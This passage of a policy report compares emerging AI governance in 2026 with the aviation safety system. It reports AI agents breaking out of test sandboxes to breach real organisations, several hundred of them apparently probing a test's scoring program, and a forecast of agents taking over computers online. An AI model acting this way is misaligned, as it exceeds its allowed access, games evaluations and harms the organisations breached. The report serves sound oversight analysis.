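The brief shows why governments might want a panel that doesn't need their approval. Delegates from 195 countries could hardly have agreed in ten weeks on an account of what an American company's systems had done. The drawbacks of this speed are that the Panel released an "advance unedited version" and that no government has to accept its conclusions.

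### The plan for May 2027

The Panel's next yearly report is due before the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The members plan to consult outside experts more widely first, which could correct some of the preliminary report's weaknesses. They could also use the consultation to agree on a scale for expressing uncertainty and a way to record dissent, since the resolution doesn't prevent either. They also intend to write briefs on child safety, the environment and how well governance tools work.

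Governments may need the report for negotiations as well as discussion. On 23 November 2026, Guterres asked them to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). If they take up his request, the New York meeting will fall about halfway through the negotiations.

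## 2026: calls for an aviation-style regime and the parts that exist

Company heads and ministers had been calling for common AI standards for months before Guterres asked for a global framework in November 2026. Much of the urgency came from security tests in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems. Few who called for standards named aviation as the model, and those who did meant different parts of it.

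### Agents that broke out of their tests

Developers measure how well an agent can hack by giving it a practice target inside a sandbox, a group of computers that should have no outside connections. In 2026, several of these sandboxes turned out to be connected to outside systems.

The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

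On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests since April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Google's Gemini hacked three websites during a test in May, according to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026).

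Three leading developers had the same kind of failure within about four months. A rule on releasing models would not have prevented these breaches, because they happened during the developers' own tests.

The incidents caused little known damage, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). But he fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast. The incidents themselves support a narrower conclusion, that developers could not reliably contain the agents they already had.

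### Which proposals name aviation

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, made the most direct appeal to aviation. On 17 September she wrote on LinkedIn that passengers arrive safely because of hundreds, if not thousands, of standards and regulations, and that AI would eventually need "similar set-ups". According to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, she wanted Singapore first to develop ways to test AI systems, improve its ability to evaluate advanced models and give companies practical guidance. She also wanted countries to work together, and cited a yearly scientific forum that Singapore hosts. These are foundations for a national authority and for research, but they fall far short of an international body that adopts standards and audits states.

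Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, proposes regulating frontier AI as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Models above a computing threshold would have to pass tests by a qualified outside body for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

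Amodei's international plan is less like aviation's. He backed a global standards body over the summer, but his June essay describes a coalition of democracies with "compatible standards". Members would share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries, and other states could join once they met the coalition's standards. The proposed International AI Organization would also use access to chips as an incentive, but it would certify any state that met its minimum standards. ICAO admitted nearly every state and let each declare where it fell short of the standards.

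In September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, citing as a precedent the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. After the July breach, banking is probably the better comparison, because an official who saw only finished models would not have been watching the test.

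Other company heads proposed a new body without modelling it on ICAO, at least in press reports. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, according to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. The forum would combine tasks that ICAO and the IPCC perform separately. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also suggested a technical standards body and an American-led forum for evaluation, according to InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026). The leaders' lunch where they discussed these ideas produced nothing binding, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

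The other governments at the summit had a more immediate worry about losing access to American models. A few days earlier, the United States had barred Anthropic from exporting its Mythos and Fable models, after reports that users could get around their safeguards. President Macron warned that Washington's ability to switch off access overnight could also hurt American AI companies. He wanted democratic countries to agree on common standards in the following months. For these governments, a standard would be more useful if it came with a promise of access. Amodei listed "structured access to frontier models" among the areas for cooperation, and the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to The Indian Express. Such a scheme would resemble aviation's mutual recognition of certificates only if every country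 that met an agreed standard could join.

At the UN General Assembly in September, almost two thirds of leaders mentioned AI in their speeches. Türkiye proposed a UN convention and Singapore a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. Britain suggested global principles, while Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting. In a declaration led by Finland and Norway, more than 30 countries asked governments to build on existing UN bodies and explore whether AI needs a new one. Singapore used aviation as its example of safety, but the framework convention it proposed resembles the climate treaty of 1992 more than the Chicago Convention.

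Most of those who named ICAO itself were academics. Stan Karanasios of the University of Queensland suggested ICAO and the International Atomic Energy Agency as possible models. He cited ICAO's standards, compliance audits and analysis of incidents, and argued that an imperfect international body would be better than trusting AI companies, according to the publication Human Resources Director. Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, suggested in a Straits Times article, *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, that the UN could eventually sponsor a treaty and an agency "akin to ICAO". He proposed that the United States and China agree first and bring in other countries later. He thinks any global agreement without these two would fail.

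### The case against

President Trump, who opposes AI legislation, rejected the calls for a slowdown, arguing that China could overtake the United States. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His argument is stronger against a general slowdown than against common standards, because those would also apply to Chinese developers if China accepted them. But the United States would need a way to check China's compliance, and nobody has yet shown how to do that.

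The Chinese government objected for almost the opposite reason. It warned against "fearmongering" after Amodei's September essay, which also supported keeping advanced chips from China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. China does not seem to oppose international standards in principle. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a largely Chinese group of experts with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, argued for a UN-centred system and widely accepted standards, and criticised export controls. The dispute is therefore partly about who would write the rules and whether the same countries would control the supply of chips.

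Some critics outside China also object to the coalition. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei claims, governance can't be limited to one alliance. It proposes a UN process on verification and a body with wider legitimacy that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. ICAO has no comparable power over aircraft, so governments would have to give an AI agency more authority than they have given ICAO.

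Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. Aircraft makers also help write ICAO's standards, but governments adopt them and national authorities apply them. Amodei wants legislation, but he also argues that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If legislation stalls, the voluntary standards could become permanent.

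In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi worries that even the best company's standards are too low. Amodei hopes firms will copy one another's good practices, but thezvi considers Anthropic's own "woefully inadequate". If that is right, a common standard based on what the leading company already does would make inadequate practices official.

One person who replied to Teo's post criticized the analogy itself, objecting that an aircraft does not rewrite its own operating logic and that AI also causes harms, such as manipulation and loss of privacy, that don't resemble accidents (The Independent Singapore's *Amid global calls for AI slowdown, Minister Josephine Teo shares her take* quotes the reply at length). Tan makes the more political objection that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety rules, while there is little agreement on how much priority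 safety should have in AI.

Amodei himself sees a danger in writing detailed standards early. He warns, from experience with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, that low-value requirements can take up 95% of a company's compliance work while some of the largest risks are left out. A company can revise its own policy fairly easily, but a law is much harder to change, and an international standard would probably be harder still.

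### The aviation system, part by part

Some parts of an aviation-style system already exist for AI, although different organisations built them for different purposes. The table shows the nearest equivalents as of December 2026.

| Part of the aviation system | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO adopts standards, and states apply them or declare a difference | SC 42, a committee of two private standards bodies; the EU's code of practice; joint tests by AI safety institutes | States have no duty to apply an international standard or report a departure |
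| National authorities certify aircraft and can ground them | The European Commission; Chinese regulators; American state laws | The powers differ widely, and no state recognises another's approval |
| Outsiders audit airlines | The voluntary White House Accord; evaluators inside companies; an Illinois law from 2028 | Auditors have no accepted safety standard to apply |
| ICAO audits states | None known | Nobody warns other states about a weak regulator |
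| Independent authorities investigate accidents | Reports by METR and Redwood Research on the July breach | Investigators have no legal right to the evidence |

#### Standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies that write technical standards for many industries. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, consists of national delegations with equal votes. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, considers it the most active and best-established international body in the field. By 2024 the committee had published documents on terminology, risk management and assessing the robustness of neural networks. Under one of its standards, ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can certify that a company manages its AI systematically, but the certificate does not show that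 any particular model is safe.

Companies can ignore SC 42's standards unless a law refers to them. Governments normally have no treaty duty to follow ISO standards, whereas they breach one if they ignore an ICAO standard without declaring a difference. Fort also finds the standards process slow. SC 42 works on what its members propose in response to market needs and usually revises a standard every five years, though it can do so sooner. Most of its standards cost money to read.

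Fort suggests bringing in the AI safety institutes, because they combine technical knowledge with public authority. They could work in three groups of different sizes:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten like-minded states and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the first group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
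| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

ICAO avoids some of this trade-off by giving experts and member states separate steps in one procedure. In AI governance, expertise and broad membership are in different organisations, and no fixed procedure connects them. The institutes' network runs joint tests of frontier models, which can help develop common methods, but it doesn't adopt standards that bind its members.

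The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with frontier risks. Companies that sign it promise to assess dangers such as loss of control and models helping people make biological weapons, and in most cases to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. Signing is voluntary, but companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. This gives the code legal weight that SC 42's standards usually lack. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Governments outside the EU had no vote on the code.

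#### Authorities with legal powers

The European Commission has come closest to the role of an aviation authority for frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But a developer can release a new model without the Commission's permission, whereas an aviation authority must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers.

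China does require some checks before release. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, companies must assess the security of services that could influence public opinion and register them with the authorities. Many of the requirements concern the content a service produces, including politically sensitive content, so a foreign government can learn little from these checks about whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

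US states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A developer can comply by publishing a weak safety plan and following it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Amodei, whose company supported all three, describes them as transparency legislation and now wants binding rules that go further.

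The federal government has no licensing system for frontier models, but its export ban in June showed that it can act quickly. The ban resembled the grounding of an aircraft in that Anthropic disabled access to the two models covered. But other governments had no agreed standard for judging the decision and no common procedure for deciding when the models were safe enough to return.

#### Audits of companies and of states

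On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. But it shows that the American government accepts some outside scrutiny of AI companies, although it opposes legislation and a slowdown.

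*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have also begun working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI promised in September to do the same. More than 100 experts and evaluators have signed an open letter asking all frontier developers to bring in outside evaluators. For the evaluations to be credible, according to the letter, evaluators must control what they publish, have the same access as senior employees, be safe from retaliation, and receive pay that doesn't depend on their findings.

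These conditions address the evaluators' independence, but evaluators also need a safety standard to measure companies against. Without an accepted one, they can mainly check whether a company does what it says it does. That would be useful, since a company in a hurry may drop a costly test, but it would not reveal whether the promised test was good enough. Outside audits are due to become compulsory in Illinois in 2028, and auditors there will face the same problem unless better standards exist by then.

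No international body is known to check how well states regulate AI. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has a method for assessing whether a country is ready to apply UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Governments choose whether to use the method, and it doesn't test whether a regulator can supervise a frontier developer. A state could therefore adopt a strict AI law, employ nobody to enforce it, and receive no public warning like the one ICAO gave about Thailand.

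#### Investigating the July breach

The breach of Hugging Face was an early test of how well outsiders can investigate an AI incident. The American non-profits METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. The reports appeared 44 days after the attack ended, while Annex 13 gives aviation investigators up to 12 months for a final report. Readers could compare OpenAI's account with two others and learn about the agents' large-scale cooperation and apparent motives.

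In other ways the investigation fell well short of aviation practice. METR and Redwood are private organisations without an official investigator's legal right to the evidence, so they depended on what OpenAI let them see. METR also needs developers' cooperation to test new models, which could make it harder for METR to criticise them. Nothing in either report suggests that METR held back, but aviation authorities try to avoid such conflicts by using independent investigators with legal powers. If the reports contain recommendations, no rule requires OpenAI or any government to answer them within 90 days, or at all.

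Anthropic's three breaches show another gap, because the earliest dated from April but the public learned of them only at the end of July. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The EU's code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Australia has proposed a legal duty to report incidents in which AI acts outside its developer's control. These rules should get information to national authorities sooner, but they don't create an independent investigator. California will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, and a developer in another country could learn much less from them than an airline learns from a full accident report.

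### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the incident channel but still wanted to keep chip export controls.

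Neither measure is a standard, and the announcement did not commit the two countries to write any. An incident channel could still require a few common rules. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials would need to know whether that counted as an incident, how soon to report it, and which technical records to send. The two governments could agree on these points without accepting the same limits on AI or opening their laboratories to each other's inspectors. Fort had suggested in 2024 that standards for incident response plans would suit a group that includes both countries, because such standards build trust and set a minimum level of safety.
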